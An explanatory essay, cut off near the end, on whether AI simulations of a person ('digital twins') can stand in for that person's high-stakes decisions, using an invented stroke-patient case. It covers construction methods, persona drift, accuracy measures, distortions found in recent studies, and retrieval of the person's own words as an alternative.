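# Using AI simulations of a person as proxies for their high-stakes decisions

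## What does it mean to let an AI simulation decide for a person, and how is one built?

A simulation of a person is an AI system set up to answer as a particular real person would. Companies and researchers also call it a "digital twin" or an "AI clone". Most current simulations run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The model then receives some record of the person, such as interviews, survey answers, emails or past choices.

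In an invented case, Ruth, a retired teacher of 74, lies unconscious after a stroke, and her doctors need to know whether to place a feeding tube. She left no written instructions. Her son has a program that holds six years of her emails and a long interview she once gave for a family history. He asks it what she would choose. Within seconds it replies in her dry manner, "No tube, thank you. I have had a good run." He reads this to the doctors, and they do not place the tube. Ruth never wrote those words, and neither the emails nor the interview mentions feeding tubes.

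A proxy is a person or program that decides in place of the person whose decision it is. Here the program was the proxy, and Ruth was the person represented. If her son had answered from his own knowledge of her, he would have been a surrogate, the medical term for a human proxy, usually a relative, who decides for a patient who cannot. If Ruth would have wanted the tube, the decision was a proxy error, a choice that differs from the one she would have made.

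### Three uses

Ruth's situation, in which the person represented can no longer speak, has been studied the longest. It is also common. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key medical decisions came up.

Other simulations stand in for people who are only busy or elsewhere, and who can come back and correct a mistake. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to an AI agent and then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want his advice to a chatbot version of himself, which holds about 100 conversations a day. Software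 agents that shop for their users also act for absent people. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that such an agent never observes what its user wants, and works from prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and whatever demographic data it has.

In the remaining use, someone consults a simulated boss, judge or investor to see how the real one would react to an option. HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* reports that some Uber employees rehearse presentations before "Dara AI", a simulation of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Harvard Business School lets students practise investor pitches on video avatars of its professors. This use seems the most harmless, since the real Khosrowshahi still hears the presentation and decides. But a team that drops a proposal because of the simulated boss's negative response has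 let the simulation decide, and the real boss never learns of the proposal.

### Three degrees of reliance

Even for the same use, a simulation's reply can be one opinion among several, a recommendation that people follow unless somebody objects, or the decision itself. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed a statistical predictor of patients' choices in 2014, made nearly the same distinctions. According to Funer and Hempeler, they thought it could serve as an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that gives way only to compelling reasons to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. A later proposal went further and would give an algorithm the authority to decide when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

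In Ruth's case, nobody had agreed on any of this. Her son wanted the simulation's reply as one opinion among several, but the doctors took it as an instruction. He had no other evidence to consider alongside it, so in practice it was the only opinion.

### What the proxy is supposed to track

Medical ethics has two standards for a proxy. Under substituted judgement, the proxy chooses what the person would have chosen. Under best interests, the proxy chooses what would be best for the person, which Funer and Hempeler describe as what a reasonable person would choose in the same circumstances. The two standards can lead to different decisions. If Ruth disliked hospitals so much that she would refuse a treatment with an excellent outlook, a proxy using substituted judgement would refuse it, but one using best interests may well accept it.

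The usual ranking puts a patient's own earlier statements first, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people set out their wishes while they can still decide. Where none exists, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, working out the patient's presumed wishes from known values, remarks and past choices. Only if that is impossible does the surrogate fall back on the patient's best interests. A simulation belongs in the second category, because even an accurate prediction of Ruth's wishes is an inference rather than an expression of her will. It can't be used to judge her best interests, since predicting what she would choose doesn't establish what would be good for her. Circle's employees are also seeking a substituted judgement when they ask what Allaire would say, though people in business don't use the term.

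### Four ways to build one

The oldest design contains nothing that Ruth wrote. A patient preference predictor (PPP) is a statistical model that infers a patient's likely choice from the choices of similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe the steps. Researchers survey a large sample of the public, ask what each respondent would want in various hypothetical medical situations, and record age, gender, insurance status and the like. They then work out how the answers vary with those characteristics. When a patient arrives, the staff enter her characteristics and her situation, and the model returns

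P(c | x, s),

the probability of choice c among people with characteristics x in situation s. Suppose that 70 per cent of women with Ruth's profile would refuse the tube (the figure is made up). The output is 70 per cent for Ruth and for every other woman with the same entries. Whatever sets her apart from them is lost, and the model has little to offer on a situation that the survey left out. It does have a virtue that the other designs give up. The number is plainly a statement about a group, and nobody will mistake it for Ruth's voice.

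Designs that use a language model start from the individual's own record. The most common design puts that record into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Nobody retrains the base model, meaning the general language model before anyone adds information about the individual, so only the prompt differs from person to person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used the records of people who answered more than 500 questions in a four-part study that took 145 minutes on average. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased reasoning, and prices. The model received all of one person's answers, roughly 128,000 characters, along with a new question, and answered in that person's place. A team led by J. S. Park used interviews instead of a questionnaire, with transcripts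 of two-hour conversations that ran to about 6,500 words per person (reviewed in Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*).

A simulation can answer almost any question in any format, but the record it is built from omits everything the person wasn't asked about. Kinzinger and Hartmann call every digital twin "by design a lossy representation". Shortening the record can lose more information. They built simulations from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose, and gave three models either the raw list of past questions and answers or a narrative summary of the person. With the full record, the raw list produced more accurate answers in all three models. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary a tenth as long as the original worked about as well. The results may not conflict, because that summary kept test scores with percentile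 ranks, which a narrative summary tends to blur.

The long prompt has a less obvious drawback. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that simply putting a person's information into the context doesn't specify how each piece of evidence should affect a given prediction. It proposes explicit rules for when each piece should count and in which direction. Without such rules, Ruth's son cannot tell whether the reply came from a remark she once made about hospitals or merely from her age.

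A prompt can also include a person's past decisions and the reasons they gave for them. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used this kind of prompt to predict how a participant would rate a new message on a five-step scale from very poor to very good. The prompt contained background data on the participant, up to seven earlier messages with the participant's ratings, any written comments, and an instruction to compare the new message with the old ones and stay faithful to the past ratings. This approach looks promising for a manager with hundreds of recorded approvals and rejections, because the simulation has to predict the same kind of decision. It looks much less promising for Ruth, who may never have faced a decision about life support before. For people without relevant past decisions, Earp and colleagues suggest that they could work through a series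 of forced trade-offs while still competent, perhaps as a game on a phone or in a waiting room. These choices would still be hypothetical, and people do not always do what they said they would.

Fine-tuning is the most thorough of the four. It trains the base model further on a smaller set of texts, here those of one person. The training program has the model predict each next word in Ruth's emails, then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the word she actually used more probable. After enough passes, the model tends to use her vocabulary, her subjects and her way of arguing, even when the prompt contains nothing about her. Earp and colleagues named the medical version the personalised patient preference predictor (P4). They would train it on emails, blog and social media posts, health records, transcripts of talks with doctors and questionnaires, adding what relatives say about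 the patient where these sources are insufficient. Developers could give medical material more influence by running extra passes over it. They could also build a P4 on top of a PPP by starting with a base model trained on population surveys. The P4 was a proposal in 2024, and by early 2026 researchers had only begun the first studies of whether it can work.

A fine-tuned model answers as freely as a prompted one, but it loses the documents that the prompt kept. Training turns Ruth's emails into small changes in millions of weights, so nobody can point to the message behind a reply or say when she wrote it. Retrieval, which finds and shows what a person actually said, preserves this information. A post from twelve years ago can also influence the model as much as one from last month unless somebody leaves it out, which is why Earp and colleagues want people to be able to exclude old material.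 Training a separate model for every user is expensive, and Reusens and colleagues mention a cheaper method that represents each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of shared patterns. That brings back some of the PPP's weakness, because the result can't reflect a taste that no mixture of those patterns can express.

### Why there is always an answer

Ruth's record didn't mention feeding tubes, but her son still got an answer. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and the most probable continuation of a question is an answer. Builders can instruct the model to decline when the record has too little information, but nothing in the basic mechanism makes it do so.

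Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, show how little a person's record may contribute to a simulation's answers. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the author of the posts. Then they removed the posts and ran the questionnaire again, and the models still filled it in. On openness, a small model called Gemma missed people's real scores by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts, and by 0.47 without them. The posts clearly helped in other cases, such as agreeableness, where the error of another small model, Llama 3.1, fell from 1.33 to 0.68. The models were old, the best being GPT-4, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current systems. But it is still worth asking a simulation the same question with and without the record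 to see whether the answer changes.

A simulation's choice between options can also fail to reflect any preference. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play patients, physicians or operations staff and choose between pairs of emergency department plans that traded waiting time against staffed opening hours. The models' choices depended largely on which plan was listed first. The researchers found that the plans' content helped predict the choices beyond this order effect in only two of six combinations of model and role. The agents played roles rather than named individuals, so there was no true answer to compare their choices with. But a choice that changes with the order of the options can hardly reflect anyone's considered wishes.

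What fills the gap is the base model. Peng and colleagues describe this in the terms of Bayesian statistics, the theory of how evidence should change a prior expectation:

P(answer | question, record) ∝ P(record | answer, question) × P(answer | question).

The last factor is what the base model would reply without any information about the person. The factor before it measures how well the record fits each possible answer. If Ruth's emails are equally compatible with accepting the tube and refusing it, that factor is the same for both answers and cancels out, leaving the base model's own reply. No language model literally carries out this calculation, but as the formula implies, a long record helps only as far as it bears on the question.

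Their measurements suggest that the base model strongly influences the simulations' answers even with 500 answers in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the real people, but by only 0.175 from those the same model gave with no personal information. They were closest, at 0.132, to the answers of simulations given only 14 demographic facts. The rest of the record did help to tell people apart, which is different from predicting a given person's answer. The next section covers both.

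Some of what the base model supplies is typical of people in general, or of people of a certain age, sex and education, so it fits typical people well. When Di Cursi and colleagues split their results by people's real scores, GPT-4's openness estimates were off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of the sample and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The average error, 0.50, doesn't show this difference. The rest of what the model supplies reflects its own tendencies, which may come from its training text or its developer's later adjustments. The simulations that Peng and colleagues tested expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to give correct answers to factual questions that the humans got wrong. If a family asks a simulation whether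 a patient would accept an algorithm's part in her care, the model's tendencies on that subject may skew the answer.

This confuses the two standards described above. Ruth's son asked for substituted judgement. Where the record didn't cover a question, the simulation gave him something closer to what a reasonable, well-informed and rather agreeable person would want. That is close to the best-interests standard, but it was phrased in the first person and in Ruth's voice. A doctor who applies the best-interests standard knows they are doing so.

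### Role drift

Gap-filling affects a single answer, but over a longer exchange a model playing a role can also slide back towards its defaults, which is called role drift or persona drift. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example. In its experiments, simulated Republicans and Democrats debated gun violence, racism, climate change and immigration with a third agent that was told only that it was an American. The third agent held its position, and the partisans moved towards it. They moved the same way when the researchers removed the neutral agent. Pairs of Republicans talking to each other also grew more moderate, whereas like-minded people usually grow more extreme. When the researchers retrained the underlying model to hold different political views, the debaters shifted towards those views even though their role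 descriptions had not changed, which suggests that the conversation alone does not explain the drift.

Newer models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who tell a friend about their school day. Judges scored how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without correction, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full role description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. Using a second model to compare recent behaviour with the starting point and write specific corrections slowed it by 87 per cent, but none of these methods stopped the drift. One proposed explanation is that the role description, which comes at the start, loses influence as the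 conversation grows.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked models instructed to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic ones softened and the cold ones warmed, both drifting toward how the same model behaves without instructions. A simulation of a sharp-tongued person is therefore likely to become nicer as the conversation goes on. However, the model's default behavior isn't completely fixed either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from that of its usual helpful-assistant character. It stayed close in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when users were working through emotional troubles. Families who consult a simulated patient will mostly be having emotional conversations.

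In a simulation that runs for months, as a busy executive's might, an ordinary software fault can do the same damage faster. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that played an invented character named Paul and began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the role description when a session started but not when it resumed. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions with this fault went wrong after the agent had handled routine automated check-ins, while none of 20 did when the software sent the description every time. More worrying for a user, the fault didn't show in ordinary conversation when nobody called the agent by name. Ten such agents chatted normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking.

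Drift is the easier of the two problems to contain. Leins and colleagues note earlier findings that models stay closer to their role when someone questions them directly than when they talk freely. A single question in a fresh session, with the whole record in the prompt, should therefore produce less drift than an hour of conversation, though it won't help if the record lacks the relevant information. Panels of simulations need more care. When the agents in the study by Boresta and colleagues discussed their priorities over three rounds, the differences between their roles could disappear or even reverse, while simply averaging their separate scores kept the roles distinct.

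### Sounding like someone and choosing like someone

The "thank you" was probably what persuaded Ruth's son. These methods capture a person's style more readily than anything else about them. Six years of emails contain thousands of examples of how Ruth greets people, makes jokes and ends a message, but none of her deciding about a feeding tube. Fine-tuning improves the model's prediction of her next word, so the model learns most about what she did most often.

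The early tests that Earp and colleagues cite in support of the P4 concern writing and argument. A model fine-tuned on the publications of three of them picked up their style and manner of arguing, and another, trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that these studies did not test treatment choices. Owners of AI doubles have been enthusiastic for similar reasons. Allaire was impressed by how well his agent captured the way he thinks and writes, and a software executive who trained a double on about two million of his own words told The Straits Times that it seemed "like magic". Neither reaction was based on comparing the double's decisions with the man's own.

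A system can have either of the two abilities without the other. A PPP has no style but may still predict a choice correctly. A model can also play a character well without being able to work out which character to play. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's actual personality scores instead of their posts, its answers to the questionnaire largely matched those scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. With only the posts, its answers matched only sporadically.

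Confident wording is no better a guide, because how confidently a language model phrases a statement doesn't depend on how likely the statement is to be true. Earp and colleagues say this problem should be solved before any clinical use, and suggest that a P4 should calculate and report its own uncertainty. Ruth's son would then have seen some indication, next to the good run and the thank you, that the record held almost nothing on the subject.

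## How often does a simulation choose what the real person would choose?

Nobody can check the answer that Ruth's son received, because the only person who could correct it is unconscious. Researchers therefore test simulations on people who can still answer for themselves. They take a record from each participant, hold back some questions, put those questions to the simulation, and compare its answers with the participant's own. The result depends heavily on the scoring. One set of simulations described below can be reported as 92 per cent accurate, or as 73 per cent accurate on questions where giving everybody the most popular answer scores 59 per cent.

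### Keeping score

Individual accuracy measures how far the simulation's answer lies from the person's. Peng and colleagues calculate it as

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range),

where the mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the two answers and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the distance is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 0.833. A yes-or-no question allows no near misses, so each answer scores either 1 or 0.

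It is easy to score well on this measure when the scale is longer. If people's answers are spread evenly across the scale, a program that always picks the midpoint will miss by a quarter of the range on average, which gives it a score of 0.75 without any information about anybody. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an uninformed method on the same questions.

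A second measure, relative accuracy, accounts for people's inconsistency, since a simulation can't fairly be expected to predict people's answers better than they can themselves. It divides the simulation's accuracy by test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later, usually after two weeks in these studies. If a simulation matches people's answers 72 per cent of the time and people match their own earlier answers 82 per cent of the time, its relative accuracy is 88 per cent.

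That is sensible, but a simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match each other. Suppose Ruth would refuse the tube on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two separate days would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulation that always refused would match her on 90 per cent of days, for a relative accuracy of 110 per cent. So a score of 88 per cent leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Accuracy is limited by how settled the person's choice is. If Ruth would accept the tube on half her days and refuse it on the other half, no method can be right more than half the time, and there is no single answer to what she would have chosen.

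Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. Researchers compute it either across questions for one person or across people on one question. Suppose Ruth and Omar rate, from 1 to 7, how much they would want pain relief, the truth about their prognosis, and months of tube feeding. Ruth answers 7, 6 and 2, and Omar answers 6, 7 and 4. A program that gives 7, 6 and 3 for everybody correlates above 0.8 with each of them across the three questions, because nearly everyone would rather have pain relief than a feeding tube. Its correlation across people counts as zero on every question, because it gives everyone the same answer.

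Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both correlations for the same simulations. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce. For a proxy, the across-people correlation shows whether the simulation has captured anything specific to Ruth, and individual accuracy shows whether its answer is right. The across-questions correlation can be high even when the simulation has captured nothing specific to her and its answer is wrong.

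### The first results

Early figures were encouraging, and companies still cite similar ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults from the two-hour interviews mentioned earlier. The study's first version reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was not a raw agreement rate, and compares it with roughly 70 per cent for simulations given only demographic facts. By that comparison, the interviews added about 15 points.

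A year later Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions. Simulations built from it were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent relative to people's own consistency. They reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human participants, and the study didn't compare them with simulations built from demographics alone. Both projects relied mostly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the base models' training data.

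Park and colleagues have since rerun their study on Claude Opus 5.5, this time publishing the raw agreement along with simple baselines. Simulations given both the interview and a set of survey answers matched people on 72.8 per cent of the survey questions, while participants matched their own answers on 79.5 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 92 per cent. But giving all 1,052 people the sample's most common answer scored 59.3 per cent, so a method that ignores every difference between them has a relative accuracy of 75 per cent. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is still a good result, and it seems the fairest summary of the three.

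### Nineteen studies on new questions

The results were much weaker when Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to answer new questions. The team, based mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 studies with 1,784 participants between April and June 2025 and published them in Science Advances in September 2026. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a particular job, share a given article or accept an algorithm's part in hiring. Some of the material was unpublished, so the base model could not have seen it in training. The team gave each simulation its person's earlier answers and then the same new surveys.

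The table gives the average results for simulations with the full record and for three comparisons. Its third column shows each result's improvement over random answers (0.629) as a share of the improvement needed for perfect agreement (1). For the full record, that share is (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (1 − 0.629), or 32 per cent.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Correlation across people |
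|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's five hundred answers closed only four percentage points more of the gap to perfect agreement than giving it no personal data, and chance could easily explain the difference between using the full record and using only the 14 demographic facts. Perfect agreement is a harsh standard. If the ceiling is instead 0.82, roughly the consistency that Toubia's figures imply for these people on other questions, the full record closes 62 per cent of the gap and the model without personal data closes 55 per cent. The simulations look better on that scale, but the person's record still contributes very little.

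The record improved correlation more than accuracy, but at 0.197 the correlation is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations with demographics alone put both at 3, so each is off by one point. Simulations with full records put them at 3 and 5. Each is still off by one point, but now the right person has the higher score. A company deciding which customers to approach first can use that ranking, but it is of little help to Ruth's doctors, who have one patient and need to know what she wants.

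To check whether the model was failing to use the information it had, the researchers gave an ordinary statistical learning program the same personal records and trained it on up to 650 other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with that advantage, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Although the records drew on decades of psychological questionnaires, they apparently contained little about how people would answer these particular questions.

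The team registered its outcomes and the correlation measure before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever measure best supports their conclusion. It added the accuracy measure, the baselines in the table and the analysis of distortions afterwards. Those parts are exploratory and deserve somewhat less confidence than the correlation of 0.197.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic ways in which the simulations misrepresented people. Later studies have confirmed some and qualified others.

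Insufficient individuation means that the simulations resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If some participants would never share a certain article and others would share it at once, their simulations give answers nearer the middle. This misrepresents people with unusual wishes most, much as the personality study by Di Cursi and colleagues found larger errors for people with extreme traits. The distortion isn't inevitable, since Kinzinger and Hartmann found that the model Qwen 3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's in German survey data. Park's simulations built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the person only 61 per cent. When the interview and survey were added, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 per cent and agreement with the person rose to 73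 per cent.

Even when simulations differ from one another, they can still rely on stereotypes, answering as a typical member of the person's group would. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* gives the example of a simulation that answers as an average woman would instead of as the individual woman it is supposed to represent. Ruth's simulation might refuse the tube because retired teachers in their seventies tend to, even if her own emails suggested she would accept it. The Columbia simulations were closer to simulations built only from demographics than to the people themselves. When Park and colleagues repeated the comparison, simulations built from a short self-description leaned strongly towards the stereotype, while those built from an interview and survey leaned slightly towards the real person.

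Simulations are also more accurate for some people than for others, which Peng's team calls representation bias. Accuracy was higher for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Richer records narrowed most such gaps in Park's study. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is less than the difference in how consistent the groups' own answers were. The exception was religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. That change is small, but religion matters a good deal to what people want at the end of their lives.

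The simulations also leaned towards certain opinions. Besides the trust in people and technology described in the previous section, they were more willing than the people they simulated to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more supportive of government regulation of fees. They also rated creative ideas lower when the ideas were attributed to humans. Park and colleagues looked for a left-right lean on 92 survey questions and found practically none in the simulations with full records. These findings are compatible, because a simulation can be politically balanced on average and still be too trusting of algorithms.

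Hyper-rationality is the distortion that bears most directly on decisions. People are inconsistent, poorly informed and easily swayed by how a question is put, and the simulations were much less so. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but none in a new, unpublished one. The base model was probably reproducing the classic experiment's known result from its training data, so good performance on famous experiments is weak evidence of how simulations will perform in new situations.

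Zhang and Ma offer a medical example. Many people refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even when the disease is more dangerous, because harm from acting feels worse to them than harm from doing nothing. In such scenarios, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse. For the five models with reported figures, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of simulations refused. Most simulations therefore made what many doctors would consider the better choice, but a large share of the people they represented would have refused. Under substituted judgement, a proxy must be able to choose what the person would choose, even when that choice looks mistaken.

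Even careful users may struggle to correct for such tendencies by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict average results in five experiments, both for people and for their simulations. The effects they predicted for people were consistent with the real ones in all five experiments, but their predictions for the simulations were wrong in three.

### Would better records and newer models help?

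People who build simulations can reasonably reply that the Columbia study used the wrong records for its questions. Results from personality tests and classic puzzles about biased reasoning may do little to help a model predict whether someone will share an article. Richer or more relevant material should work better, and three of the 2026 studies support this to some degree.

Kinzinger and Hartmann built simulations of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, from Gemma 4, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, from Qwen 3. In one configuration of Qwen 3, adding the personal record raised accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study. The record helped most on questions where guessing the usual answer didn't work. The improvement is large, but the test was easier in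 one respect, because the held-back questions were drawn at random from the same survey as the record, and about two-thirds of them concerned migration, housing, work or income. Fewer than 4 per cent were about attitudes, values or personality. A model that knows someone's rent, household size and job can often deduce another fact about their circumstances, but that is quite different from predicting a choice.

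The relevance of the information in a person's record may matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had simulations fill in a personality questionnaire, the parts of the record most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the whole record, and occasionally better. Demographics alone did worse. Di Cursi and colleagues instead used social media posts, which people had written for other purposes, and found that supplying more posts did not reliably reduce the error.

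The strongest evidence for the defenders is the new version of the interview study. Its simulations scored 12.4 points higher than simulations based on demographics alone, and on a typical measure the interview and survey together removed about half of the distortion that Park and colleagues found in the demographic simulations. The simulations drew on answers stated or implied in the interviews. Even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, the transcripts stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting four-fifths of the interview at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

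Better methods can raise accuracy a little more. The same team fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and their answers to the questions it would have to predict. It scored 75.2 per cent, compared with 69.0 without this training. The trained model scored only 62.2 per cent when given demographics instead of the full records, so the individual record clearly carried useful information. This design resembles the P4 built on top of a PPP and shares its limitation, which is that somebody must first ask many other people the question that Ruth's doctors want answered. When such answers exist, a language model may not be necessary, since a conventional statistical program using survey answers and demographics scored 72.6 per cent, practically the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey in its prompt.

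It is less clear that newer models do better. The main Columbia results came from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and several Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with the random variation in its answers switched off, but its accuracy (0.752) and correlation (0.232) were only slightly higher than in the main results. Zhang and Ma compared six models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, and all scored between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. An older DeepSeek model, V3-0324, came first. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash was slightly less accurate but reproduced 11 of 16 human reasoning biases, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7. It therefore seems possible for models to become less hyper-rational without becoming more accurate overall.

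The models that Di Cursi's team tested, GPT-4 and three small open ones, are too old to help here. Claude Opus 5.5 is the most capable model in any of these studies. With the interview alone, it reached a relative accuracy of about 87 per cent, barely above the 85 reported in 2024, although the scored questions may not have been identical. No team in these studies has tested a model of that generation on the 164 Columbia outcomes. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from the models and how much from the questions. The existing results suggest that the questions account for more of it. Park's survey asked about religion, family, politics and confidence in institutions, which a life-story interview covers well, whereas the Columbia team asked about situations that its records barely covered.

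### Choices with little at stake

These figures all come from questionnaires, hypothetical scenarios and small experiments. No participant was choosing a treatment, settling a lawsuit or investing their savings. Later sections cover the consequences of errors and the few studies that come closer to such decisions, which examine patients' treatment choices and fund managers' trades.

The interview study came closest to testing real decisions with five economic games, in which participants divided or risked actual money. Park and colleagues scored the simulations by average error on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations given only demographics had an error of 0.27, and those given the interview and survey had an error of 0.29. Predicting the group average for everyone gave 0.28, while participants who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. People's choices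 were therefore fairly predictable, but the simulations predicted them only about as well as the group average did. Measured by correlation, simulations with the richest records did worse than those with demographics alone. Fine-tuning didn't help either, because the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer. The researchers suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not what they do when generosity costs them money.

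If that explanation is right, it is a problem for high-stakes uses, where people's choices can differ widely from the values they profess. Ruth's "I have had a good run" is the kind of thing people say in interviews. The simulations in the Columbia study also did worse than usual on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than another, and they tended to give the more respectable answer. Whether a patient would accept being a burden on her children is such a question.

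Simulations may also fail to account for changes in a person's circumstances. Zhang and Ma simulated people's answers at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic and included the date and what was happening at the time in the prompts. The models generally recognised this information, but it made almost no difference to their accuracy. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the prompt said about the period. People facing a serious illness often change their minds about what they want, and a simulation that responds so weakly to circumstances may keep giving the answer they would have given when they were well.

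## Is it safer to look up what the person said than to simulate what they would say?

Ruth's son could instead have asked the program for anything his mother had written about long illness. Suppose it finds an email she sent her sister in March 2022 about their aunt in a nursing home: "Poor May. Eight months in that bed." This is retrieval, and the result has a date, a recipient and a place in a longer conversation. He can read the emails around it, or ring the sister and ask what Ruth meant. He can't check "No tube, thank you" in these ways, because Ruth never wrote it and nothing shows which of her emails it is based on, if any.

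The email is a worse answer than the simulation's reply, because it doesn't mention tubes and could express either horror or only pity. But the son can see how little the email settles, which he couldn't do with the simulation's reply.

### How vector search works

A keyword search for "feeding tube" would miss the email about May. Vector search can find it because it compares meanings instead of words. The program first splits the record into short passages and stores each one with its date, sender, recipient and a link to the original. An embedding model, a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, then turns every passage into a list of numbers called a vector. When someone types a question, the same model turns that into a vector too. The program compares the question q with each passage p by their cosine similarity,

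cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|).

Here q · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then ranks the passages by score and shows the top few word for word, with their dates and sources.

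Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. All the values here are invented.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: would she want a feeding tube? | (4, 3) | |
| "Poor May. Eight months in that bed." | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "The hospital has put its parking charges up again." | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| "The beans are up at last." | (−3, 4) | 0 |

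For the email about May, the products add up to 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A bad ranking can hide a passage from the son, but it can't attribute to Ruth something she never wrote, because no step in this process writes new text.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

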